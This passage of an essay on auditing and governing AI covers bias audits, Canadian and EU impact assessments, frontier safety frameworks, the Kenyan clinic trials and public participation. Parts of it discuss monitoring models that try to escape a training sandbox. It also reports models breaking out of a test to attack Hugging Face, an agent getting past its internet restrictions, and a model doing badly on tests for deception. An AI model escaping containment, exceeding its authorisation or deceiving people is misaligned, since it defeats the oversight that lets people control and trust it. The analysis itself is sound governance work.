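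Speech recognition shows why audits need to cover both the model and how it is used. These systems make more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and a provider can measure that. If a court uses the software for its transcripts, the mistakes can enter the official record and affect a case. A provider that doesn't know the court is a customer can't check for these effects, and the court may not know that error rates differ between groups of speakers.

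Raman and colleagues also think that disclosure requirements can change behaviour, since companies have sometimes fixed or withdrawn a system after an embarrassing audit. They concede that disclosure doesn't guarantee accountability. New York's Local Law 144 is a fair test because it is mainly a disclosure law, and the department responsible for reading the published audits apparently missed most of their faults, even though the audits used a standard calculation and covered only 32 companies. Reports on how a chatbot adapts to its users would be longer and much harder to compare.

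A company may also have good reason not to know its users' race or religion. Auditing by group requires someone to record or guess these attributes, and Raman and colleagues accept that disclosure can cause harm if it exposes sensitive information.

### Whether capability is the obstacle

The models in these experiments were far less capable than today's frontier models. Most of the language models that Zollo and colleagues tested had between 2 and 9 billion parameters and were small enough to run on a good home computer. Even an auditor who could write better summaries than any of them would have had no selection rate to calculate. The models were hard to audit because users could ask so many different things and the models could answer in so many different ways.

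Counting doesn't get harder as models become more capable. An auditor can also run a name-swap test without understanding the model, just by checking whether the answers change with the name.

A tool's capability starts to matter when someone asks whether a gap between groups is justified. Under Title VII, an employer whose hiring tool has an impact ratio of 0.67 can defend it as job-related, but a court needs evidence that the tool picks better workers. Experienced recruiters could rate the applicants again, but if the tool is better at this than they are, their disagreement proves little. The employer could wait and see how the new staff perform, but it wouldn't learn how the people it turned away would have performed.

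The same difficulty affects some common measures of fairness. Auditors can calculate an impact ratio, or the difference that Biswas and colleagues use, from the system's answers alone. Equality of opportunity compares how often the system approves the people in each group who should be approved, so the auditor has to know who those people are. Buolamwini and Gebru could look up the correct answers for face classification, but nobody can look up which of 440 applicants would have done the job well.

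With open-ended answers, the hard cases are those in which people can't tell which of two answers is better:

- **Medical advice.** A man and a woman with the same symptoms may get different treatment plans, and sometimes they should. If the system outperforms doctors, a panel of doctors can't reliably separate bias from a sound medical reason that they don't know about.
- **Pension or legal advice.** Two clients whose circumstances differ only in their names get different strategies. Which one is better may not become clear for years.
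- **Computer code.** A model could write slightly less secure programs for some users than for others, and reviewers might miss the flaws.

In these cases, an auditor who repeats a name swap often enough to rule out chance can still show that the answers differ by group, but not which group got worse answers. Having another model grade the answers is inexpensive, but Zollo and colleagues cite research suggesting that such graders can put too much weight on style and miss deeper bias. The grader may also have learned the same prejudices as the model being audited.

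Sometimes patient outcomes can show whether a system is biased. A hospital could compare recovery rates among men and women who followed the system's advice, without anyone having to judge the advice itself. It would need enough patients and a way to account for other differences between them, and it would discover any harm only after some patients had suffered it.

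## Can an impact assessment cover a model with no fixed purpose?

An impact assessment should identify harms before they happen. To do that, the assessor has to know what people will use the system for and whom that will affect.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system to make or support administrative decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines these as decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. It does this when design begins and again before launch, then publishes the result.

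The risk answers can earn up to 169 points:

| Subject | Most points |
|---|---|
| Data | 55 |
| Impact on people | 52 |
| Project | 22 |
| System | 17 |
| Algorithm | 15 |
| The decision itself | 8 |

A score of up to 25% puts a system at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III, and anything higher at Level IV. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as more human involvement in decisions. Suppose a system scores 90 points, or 53%, which is Level III. If the department's safeguards score at least 62 of the 77 points available, the department can take 15% off the risk score. That leaves 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II.

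Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows how the department filled in an older version of the form. Officers recalculate employment insurance payments when new information arrives, about 300,000 times a year. The department trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise the payment, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that it could close the "no change" cases. The project was rated Level I, so the department needed no peer review and didn't have to notify claimants that a model was involved.

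The department answered "no" to the form's questions about whether its clients were particularly vulnerable and whether the stakes were very high, although many people claim this insurance because they have lost a job. It consulted nobody outside the federal government. To explain why the effects on people's rights, equality and privacy would be slight, it pasted in the same paragraph about reducing the backlog.

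It did describe the worst case, in which someone entitled to more money doesn't get it, and it gave the model's accuracy on "no change" claims as 90%. If that means one in ten closed cases was wrong, every 100,000 closures would include 10,000 mistakes. Officers make random checks and will redo the calculation for any claimant who asks about their file, but claimants may not know they have a reason to ask.

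A reader can argue with these answers because they concern a particular decision about a particular group. The developer of a large language model has no such decision or group to enter. The questions about the decision and its impact account for 60 of the 169 points, and the Treasury Board Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A developer that followed this advice would get a lower risk score the less it knew about its customers.

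Canada requires government departments, rather than model developers, to complete impact assessments. A department that built a benefits tool on a language model could complete the form. It would have to review its answers whenever the system's functions or scope changed, which might be hard to notice if the supplier updates the model.

### Europe's fundamental rights assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act also assigns the assessment to the organisation that uses a system, which the law calls the deployer. According to Agent Liability's *Interactive tools for EU AI Act compliance* (2026), the article applies to public bodies, providers of public services, and companies that use certain systems to judge creditworthiness or price insurance. They must complete the assessment before they first use a high-risk system. A private employer that screens job applicants with AI usually isn't covered.

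The duty falls on deployers because the assessment is about a setting that the developer may never see. Two banks could buy the same credit-scoring system, and one might lend mostly to students and the other to farmers. Each bank knows its own customers but knows much less about the model, though the developer's documentation may help.

Article 27 requires an impact assessment for particular uses, so it can miss a use that nobody planned. A council that buys a chatbot to draft emails does not need an assessment until its staff start asking the chatbot which claimants to refuse.

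No deployer has to do any of this yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date covers the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 27. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless substantially modified, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

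The amendments also let a deployer refer to parts of its data protection assessment instead of repeating them. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of European digital rights groups, welcomes the decision to keep Article 27 but warns that some deployers may cite their data protection assessment and skip the one Article 27 requires. A data protection assessment covers harm from handling personal data, and in practice most organisations concentrate on security, so it could easily miss harm from the automation itself.

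### Assessing the model's systemic risks

The AI Act gives makers of the most capable general-purpose models duties beyond documentation, because the law treats these models as a possible source of systemic risk, meaning harm on a very large scale. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. The code is voluntary, and the European Commission says this chapter is relevant to only a few providers.

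CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the law firm guide BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describe the procedure. With an attack on a power grid as the example, it would go roughly like this:

1. The company identifies the risk that its model could help someone attack a grid.
2. It writes scenarios for how that might happen, including which steps an attacker can't manage today and which of those the model could do.
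3. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares this with its criteria for an acceptable risk.
4. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards, such as filtering the training data or limiting who gets access, and assesses the risk again.
5. It sends a report to the EU's AI Office before it puts the model on the market.

The company repeats the assessment before major updates and reviews the whole framework at least once a year. Neither step requires a list of customers, because a model that can find weaknesses in a power grid's software can do so whether its customers are schools or banks.

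### Capability thresholds

Many developers had already adopted frontier safety policies, which commit them to particular safeguards once a model becomes dangerous enough. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies use capability thresholds. A sample policy from METR includes thresholds for the ability to help disable critical infrastructure at scale and the ability to automate AI research so fast that safety work can't keep up. Developers rely mainly on tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

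OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. The company won't release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

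According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since suggested shared limits on how far AI's general abilities may exceed those of humans. They want companies to show adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. They argue that even a system that shares human aims could escape human control if it far surpassed what people can understand. The requirements for crossing the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

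OpenAI prefers to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity figures and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable in practice without crossing a limit. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published.

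### Safety cases

A threshold determines when a company needs safeguards, and a safety case is the argument that those safeguards are good enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments.

An invented and much simplified safety case for a training run might look like this:

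| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | It is acceptably safe to continue this run, because the model won't reach any computer outside the laboratory |
| Argument | The model's closed test environment has no route to the internet, and monitoring software will stop the run if the model looks for one |
| Evidence | Earlier models tried to get out for two weeks and failed; the monitoring caught 97 of 100 escape attempts that staff staged |
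| Assumption | The new model isn't much better than the earlier ones at escaping, or than the staff at hiding an attempt |

Laying out the argument this way shows a reviewer which parts to question. Even at a 97% detection rate, if the model makes ten separate attempts, there is a 26% chance that the monitoring misses at least one. The assumption is weaker still. The company is training a new model because it expects it to be more capable, so evidence from earlier models may be out of date by the time the training run ends.

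OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

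卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that, under the guidelines, one team writes the case and someone outside that team writes a dissent looking for flaws in it. The training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. Auditors get enough access to check the case, and the company publishes its findings after a serious incident.

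The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not what happens when staff or customers use the model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks they might not be enough, but that following them in full would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases.

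### Starting from people or from the model

If a benefits office builds an advice service on a frontier model, an impact assessment starts with the claimants. The assessor might ask what happens to someone who follows wrong advice and misses a deadline, or whether people who speak little English would get worse advice, but would have little reason to ask whether the model could hack into a bank.

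The developer's framework starts with what the model can do, so it would cover the break-in. But a threshold for cyberattacks would not cover missed deadlines, even if 50,000 people missed one. The framework also covers only abilities that somebody thought to list.

Both kinds of assessment could miss some harms. If 2,000 offices use the same model and each wrongly turns away five people a year, the total is 10,000 people a year. Each office sees five cases, which look like ordinary mistakes, while the developer is watching for catastrophes. Someone would have to collect the offices' records to see the pattern, and neither kind of assessment requires that.

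### Who decides which impacts count

Ethics scholars' main objection is that the organisations under scrutiny write the assessments. Selbst's point about the discretion of firms also applies to the Canadian form, on which a department decided that its own clients weren't vulnerable. European companies can also decide that a system used in a high-risk area isn't high-risk. They still have to register it publicly, but EDRi and its partners complain that the 2026 amendments no longer require them to publish their reasons.

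Developers have even more discretion over thresholds, because they choose which abilities count as dangerous and what level of each is unacceptable. The EU's code limits this discretion by requiring a report to a regulator, but the company still develops the scenarios and the criteria for acceptable risk. There would be a threshold for discrimination or lost jobs only if someone decided to include one.

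The usual remedy is to give affected people a say, as Reisman and colleagues proposed. A benefits agency can invite claimants and their advocates, but a developer with customers in every industry has no comparable group. Altman and Brockman say that society should decide how far AI may surpass people, but they leave open how companies would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

### Whether assessments change decisions

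There is some evidence that thresholds and safety tests influence developers' decisions. In August 2026 OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the decision to early signs that OpenAI's Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and to an incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI also left many other tasks paused while it moved them to more secure systems, and it estimated that its new monitoring added 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

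The following month it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had done worse than its predecessor on tests for deception and for going beyond what a user had authorised. This is a cleaner example because the tests came before any release. But Altman described the decision as normal business, since users wouldn't have liked the model, so the company might have cancelled it even without a safety process.

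Warnings don't always lead to action, though. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation carried by DT Next, reports that two employees told executives months before the July attack that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to keep the release on schedule. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. OpenAI told the newspaper that it takes such concerns seriously.

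There is less evidence for impact assessments. Article 27 has no track record yet. The Canadian insurance form lists no trade-offs between claimants and the programme and contains no indication that the department changed its plans because of the assessment, though one form can't show what other departments did.

### Forecasting a better planner

The Treasury Board Secretariat warns that risks are difficult to fully anticipate during development, even for the simple systems its form covers. Forecasting should be harder still when a system plans better than the forecaster. A chess player can't predict a much stronger program's moves, or she would play as well as it does. She can still predict that she will lose, because she knows the program's goal and the rules. The assessor of a general-purpose model may not know what goals users will give it, or whether it will stick to them.

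OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks went wrong during limited staff use in ways that the company's earlier tests hadn't predicted. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and then restored limited access. This is only weak evidence about models that plan better, because OpenAI stresses the model's persistence, which gave it more chances to do something unwanted. A less capable model that kept going as long might also have surprised its testers.

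An assessor can avoid predicting a model's plans by limiting what the model can reach. The assessor then has to forecast whether a barrier that engineers can inspect will hold. OpenAI now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access. But engineers still have to find every gap, and in September one of OpenAI's agents found one in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Isolation is also much harder to maintain after release, because customers want models that can reach their email and files.

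The Treasury Board Secretariat and OpenAI both respond by repeating the assessment as they learn more. This works when someone notices the early failures and can undo them. The Canadian department can reopen a claim it closed by mistake, but a developer can't take back working instructions for an attack once its model has given them to someone.

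## Does testing a system where it is used avoid the problem?

Many ethics scholars reply that nobody needs to evaluate a general-purpose model for every possible use. A clinic that adopts one has its own standard of success, clinicians who can recognise a bad prescription, and patients who can complain. The clinic can test the model for its own purpose and ignore other uses.

Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, compares testing an AI system where it is used to testing a drug. Researchers test a drug for a specific illness, dose and type of patient, rather than for safety in general. A drug trial also doesn't require anyone to understand how the drug works, because the researchers can count how many patients recover. If AI systems can be tested the same way, the testers don't need to be as capable as the system.

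### Versions of the argument

Safety engineers have long assessed systems for the conditions in which they will be used, such as particular roads, speed limits and weather for a self-driving car. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety and contrasts it with "upstream" work on frontier models, such as testing whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

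The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) go further in *AI safety is not a model property*, where they say they think that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without naming a setting. For example, a phishing email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the harm comes from the web page it links to, which the model never sees. A model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, like the scanners that already filter email.

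They limit the claim in two ways. Some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so training a model to refuse to produce it is worthwhile. They are also writing mainly about misuse, and think the argument is weaker for problems such as bias. The reply *AI safety is sometimes a model property* objects to blanket rules in either direction, since some safety measures work best in the model and others in the product or the setting. Given these exceptions, the two positions are fairly close.

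*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares a well-known 2016 list of safety problems with real failures. In one case, a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years on a cancer advice tool built on IBM's Watson. Privacy law kept the developers from using patient records, so they trained it on guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general to help, and it couldn't adapt when a new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer. No doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients before the project closed.

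Other researchers want to test the setting as well as the model, not instead of it. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Large Language Models*, propose three kinds of audit:

- A governance audit examines the developer, including its procedures, its records and who is responsible for what.
- A model audit examines the model before release, including its performance, its handling of unexpected input, its truthfulness, and how easily someone can extract private training data from it.
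- An application audit examines a product built on the model. Auditors check that its purpose is legal and fits the model's documented limits, then study its effects on people before and after launch.

Each audit informs the others. Application auditors learn about a model's weaknesses from the model audit, and developers learn what to fix from records of products in use. Mökander and colleagues would make the first two audits compulsory for developers but use application audits more selectively, so many settings would go unaudited even under their plan.

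*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, divides evaluation into three layers according to how much context the evaluator considers. The first is capability, such as how often a model states falsehoods. The second is human interaction, such as whether users believe the falsehoods, and the third is systemic impact, such as whether people lose trust in the news. Most of the existing safety evaluations of generative AI that the team collected in October 2023 covered capability, and few covered the other two layers.

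Some safety researchers share this interest. In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, who come from both fields, propose studying AI accidents together with the organisations and people involved.

### A language model in a clinic

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as interns. As clinicians fill in a patient's record, a tool called AI Consult sends it to a language model, GPT-4o, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. They must open and acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but they make every decision themselves.

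Combining the two frameworks gives five things to examine:

| Layer | What examiners could measure |
|---|---|
| Developer | How the company tested and documented the model; whether it warns customers before changing it |
| Model | How well the model answers medical questions |
| Application | Whether the tool's advice on real patients is right; whether the patients recover |
| Human interaction | Whether clinicians accept good advice and reject bad advice |
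| Systemic impact | Antibiotic use and costs across the clinics; whether clinicians lose skills |

Researchers have studied several of these layers, including the model. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 written cases. Panels of doctors rated the answers without knowing who or what had written them. GPT-4o was not one of the five models, so the study doesn't show how well the clinics' own tool would have done.

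At the application layer, even experts reviewing a tool in a narrow setting can disagree. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 random cases from an early version of the tool and judged none of its advice unsafe. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that a panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful advice in 7.8% of them. At that rate, 100 random cases should include about eight with harmful advice, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the quality team finding none. Either the two groups applied different standards or the tool had got worse. The panel also found that 67 harmful recommendations had ended up in the final notes, though the tool had helped clinicians remove a risk from their own notes in 118 cases.

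Penda then redesigned the tool and gave it to about half its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without it. Independent doctors who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. When GPT-4.1 rated the notes, the reduction in treatment errors was 22%. Every clinician who answered a survey said the tool improved their care. But the share of patients who said they weren't feeling better was 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes both GPT-4.1 and the model behind the tool.

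### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that had a stricter design and measured patient outcomes. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. The University of Birmingham, whose researchers helped run the trial, calls it one of the first randomised trials to test how generative AI affects patient outcomes.

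| | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly lower for clinicians without the tool. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. The two results probably differ because the groups were spread unevenly. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. Neither difference was statistically significant.

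The notes did improve, and experts were more likely to rate the diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the record as good when the clinician had the tool. Korom and colleagues had also found better notes without clear evidence of healthier patients. An assessor who relied on expert ratings would therefore conclude that the tool works, even though its effect on recovery is still unknown.

This choice matters more as systems become more capable. As with bias in medical advice, doctors can't reliably judge a system that outperforms them, and counting recoveries instead requires many patients. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital stays would require more than 100,000 patients. They also say it is still unclear which outcome is right for a general-purpose tool used across primary care.

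Other researchers have chosen outcomes that are easier to measure. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot on 2,069 patients in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. According to *Accountability for large language models in health care*, the chatbot cut the average consultation from 4.41 minutes to 3.14, and patients found communication easier. A hospital manager would care about those results, but they don't show whether the patients were treated correctly.

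The Kenyan trial also tested how people used the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate, and about 4% as at least somewhat unsafe. Clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The experts thought clinicians' choices about whether to follow the advice were unjustified 71.6% of the time. Testing the model alone would not have revealed this problem with how clinicians used the advice, and a better model might not fix it.

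Patients never saw the tool's screen, so those who got poor treatment would have had trouble knowing whether the clinician or the software was at fault. Their complaints would therefore have been a weak safeguard.

A field trial can also miss rare harms. If the tool's advice seriously injured one patient in 10,000, there would be a 63% chance that none of the 4,693 patients in the AI group would be injured this way. Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day, so using the tool for all of them would seriously injure about 36 people a year.

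Trial results also go out of date. The version of GPT-4o in the trial was more than a year old by the time Nature Medicine accepted the paper in June 2026. The tool's designers made it easy to swap in another model, and Agweyu and colleagues warn that their findings describe one moment rather than a fixed level of ability.

### Cascading effects

A clinic tool also has parts besides the model, such as instructions, filters and databases, often from different companies. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses the word "cascade" for the way these parts change each other's behaviour.

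They imagine a mental health chatbot that a company offers its staff:

1. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed.
2. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights.
3. Another company's software reads all this and classifies it as a crisis.
4. A language model receives the crisis plan and writes a reply to match.
5. The system files a formal report about the employee.

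Each part may do its job reasonably well, yet a moment of stress has become an official case, and no company in the chain can see the whole process. An auditor who tests only the language model would see a suitable reply to a crisis, while one who tests the whole chatbot might notice too many reports but not know which part to fix.

A part can also change after the audit. Suppose a supplier tightens a filter to block discussion of overdoses. A clinic's tool might then stop warning about dangerous doses, although nobody at the clinic changed anything. Retesting every combination is rarely practical, because a product with ten parts that can each be on or off has 1,024 configurations.

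Neumann and Singh recommend tracing how data change at each step, testing different configurations, and checking whether safety features still work when other parts change. Their paper is an argument with no experiment, so it doesn't show how often cascades cause harm. Penda's team found a small real example while testing the Kenyan tool. Acknowledging a red alert made the model check the record again before the clinician had finished writing, which could produce another red alert, and so on. The team found and fixed the fault because they were testing the tool in the clinic's own software. For a product with stable parts, cascades are a reason to test it where it is used and to retest it when a part changes.

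### Four hard cases

Criminals don't ask anyone to audit their use of a model, and the clinic's audit has no bearing on someone who uses the same model to write malicious software. Narayanan and Kapoor would protect the targets instead. That is sensible for phishing, because email scanners exist, but less reassuring for biological weapons. In 2024 they argued that the information was already online and that the hard steps were obtaining materials and working with them in a laboratory. That argument depends on what models can help with, which can change, so someone has to test the models themselves to learn whether it still holds. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend such tests as early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They want outsiders to lead the tests, because a developer that can't prevent a misuse has a reason not to discover it.

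AI agents are hard to test in any one setting because they choose their own steps and can create new settings. An agent that takes five steps, with 20 tools to choose from at each step, has 3.2 million possible sequences, and Neumann and Singh point out that some agents also find new tools as they work. As with impact assessments, limiting what the system can reach helps, though customers often want it to have broader access. If a clinic's agent can only read records and draft notes, an auditor can check those permissions and test the drafts.

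Models that a laboratory uses only internally still have a setting where they can be tested, but the users, the experts and the people who might complain all work for the developer. Mökander and colleagues cover this case with the governance audit rather than the application audit. They want auditors to examine the safeguards on high-risk projects that companies prefer not to discuss publicly. But the auditors would report mainly to the company's management, and such reports usually stay private, so outsiders might never hear about a problem.

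Finally, testing can itself cause harm. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car on a test drive killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The operator had been looking at her phone. Managers could have reviewed how operators behaved, but Raji and Dobbe note that they rarely did, and federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also began during a test. Field trials are acceptable in medicine partly because a mistake usually harms one person at a time and because patients consent, whereas the woman in Tempe had not consented to the test.

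### Which risks the reply covers

Testing a system where it is used works well for harms that affect identifiable people, appear soon and happen often enough to count, such as bad medical advice, unfair selection, and users trusting a tool too much or too little. The model's many other abilities don't prevent this kind of testing. It can work even for a system that is better than every doctor, as long as testers count recoveries and don't rely only on doctors' opinions.

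Testing a system where it is used works less well for agents and for products whose parts keep changing, because the version the auditors tested may no longer exist. It does little about deliberate misuse elsewhere, very rare or delayed harms, and models that never leave the laboratory. It is also the wrong way to test for the risk of an irreversible catastrophe, as Karnofsky's comparison with road tests shows.

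Even where the method works, it takes a lot of resources. The Kenyan trial needed 103 clinicians and almost 10,000 patients to study one tool in one network of clinics, with one version of a model, and it did not establish whether patients benefited. A small clinic or a school could not run a similar trial each time its supplier released an update. Most would have to rely on tests done elsewhere, on other people and perhaps on another version of the model.

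## What can the public judge about systems beyond its expertise?

The patients in the Kenyan trial could tell researchers whether they felt better, but not whether the software had given their clinician good advice. Members of the public who help to govern AI face the same difficulty, because organisers may ask them three different things:

| What organisers ask | Example | What people need in order to answer |
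|---|---|---|
| What people want | Should a chatbot share political opinions? | Their own values |
| What has happened to them | Did the software misunderstand your accent? | Their own experience |
| Whether a system is safe or correct | Could the model help someone attack a power grid? | Technical skill, or advice from someone who has it |

Only questions about safety and correctness require technical skill. A retired bus driver knows as well as any engineer whether she wants software to decide on her pension, and she knows better than the engineer what happened when she phoned to complain. She can't tell from one refusal whether the office refuses people like her more often than others, but someone else can find out by collecting and counting many such reports.

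Real exercises often mix the questions. In one set of pilot studies, OpenAI had around 1,000 people review both its models' behaviour and proposed rules for the models. People may need to know whether an answer is right to review it, while approving a rule mostly expresses what they want. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports on three rounds of surveys between March and August 2025, in which people consistently said that AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives. That is a judgement about competence, but the answers may reflect how people feel about politicians more than what they know about AI.

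Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, argue that people with modest technical skills can still question AI systems by asking why a system frames a question in a particular way, or whose knowledge it leaves out. They examined four AI literacy frameworks, including those of UNESCO and the US Department of Labor, and found that all four train people to use AI carefully rather than to help govern it. But Lund and Teel didn't test how well people can question AI systems this way, and someone who notices a slanted answer may still not know whether its facts are true.

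### Participation without power

Organisers can also ask suitable questions and then ignore the answers. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) draws on two earlier warnings about this. Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, where a company uses people's data or labour without consent or pay, from participation as consultation, such as a single focus group. They contrast both with participation as justice, a lasting relationship in which a community helps decide whether and how to build a system. *Power to the People?* (Birhane and colleagues, 2022) compares projects by how much they empower participants, what participants get in return and how long they are involved.

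Suresh and colleagues reviewed how developers of general-purpose models involve outsiders and found that most methods gave them little power. In training by human feedback, raters apply standards the developer has already set. Outside red-teaming experts may discuss the results with the developer, but the developer decides what to change.

Suresh and colleagues call this limit the "participatory ceiling" and give two reasons. First, developers have little incentive to share control, since they answer to shareholders and usually face no legal liability for what happens in later use. Second, local knowledge is of little use for a model that is supposed to work everywhere. A teacher can say a lot about the risks of an AI tutor in her classroom, but much less about whether a model should prioritize "being respectful" or "conveying clear intentions".

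Their solution is to add participation at two levels above the general model. They borrow the names from carpentry:

- The foundation is the general-purpose model, which the developer maintains.
- The subfloor is a set of shared data, tests and rules for one field, such as healthcare. A union, charity or local government might run it.
- The surface is a particular product in a particular place.

One of their three case studies is software that transcribes medical appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. At the subfloor, patient organisations would pool recordings of different dialects and accents to help the software understand them. They would also name the dangers to test for. Black midwives, for instance, would advise on maternal health. Without this shared work, every clinic would have to repeat the same tests, and a single clinic might lack enough recordings of a less common dialect.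 At the surface, patients and staff would decide whether to accept or refuse the software.

Asking patients to check AI-written notes makes good use of what they know. A patient can tell whether the notes record what she said, however capable the model becomes, but she is less able to judge a diagnosis the software suggests.

The case studies are hypothetical, though, so they don't show that patient groups would have the time or money for this work. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that it could burden people who already have little power, and that it's unclear who should be responsible for a harm that passes from one level to the next. The subfloor is also ill-suited to handling dangers from the general model itself. A patient organisation, for example, has no special knowledge of whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

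### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried to bring the public into the training of a general-purpose model. They used Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and an AI model uses it to choose between possible answers. Training then reinforces the kind of answer it chose. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they let the public write the list:

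1. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative of the country by age, gender, income and geography. They screened out people who hadn't heard of generative AI, because pilot studies without the screening had attracted spam.
2. They put 21 example statements on Polis, an online voting platform. Participants voted on at least 30 statements before they could add their own. In total they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
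3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.
4. Software sorted the voters by their votes and found two groups with different opinions. It then scored how far both groups agreed with each statement.
5. The researchers merged similar statements among the top scorers and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

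With two groups, the score is a simple product:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

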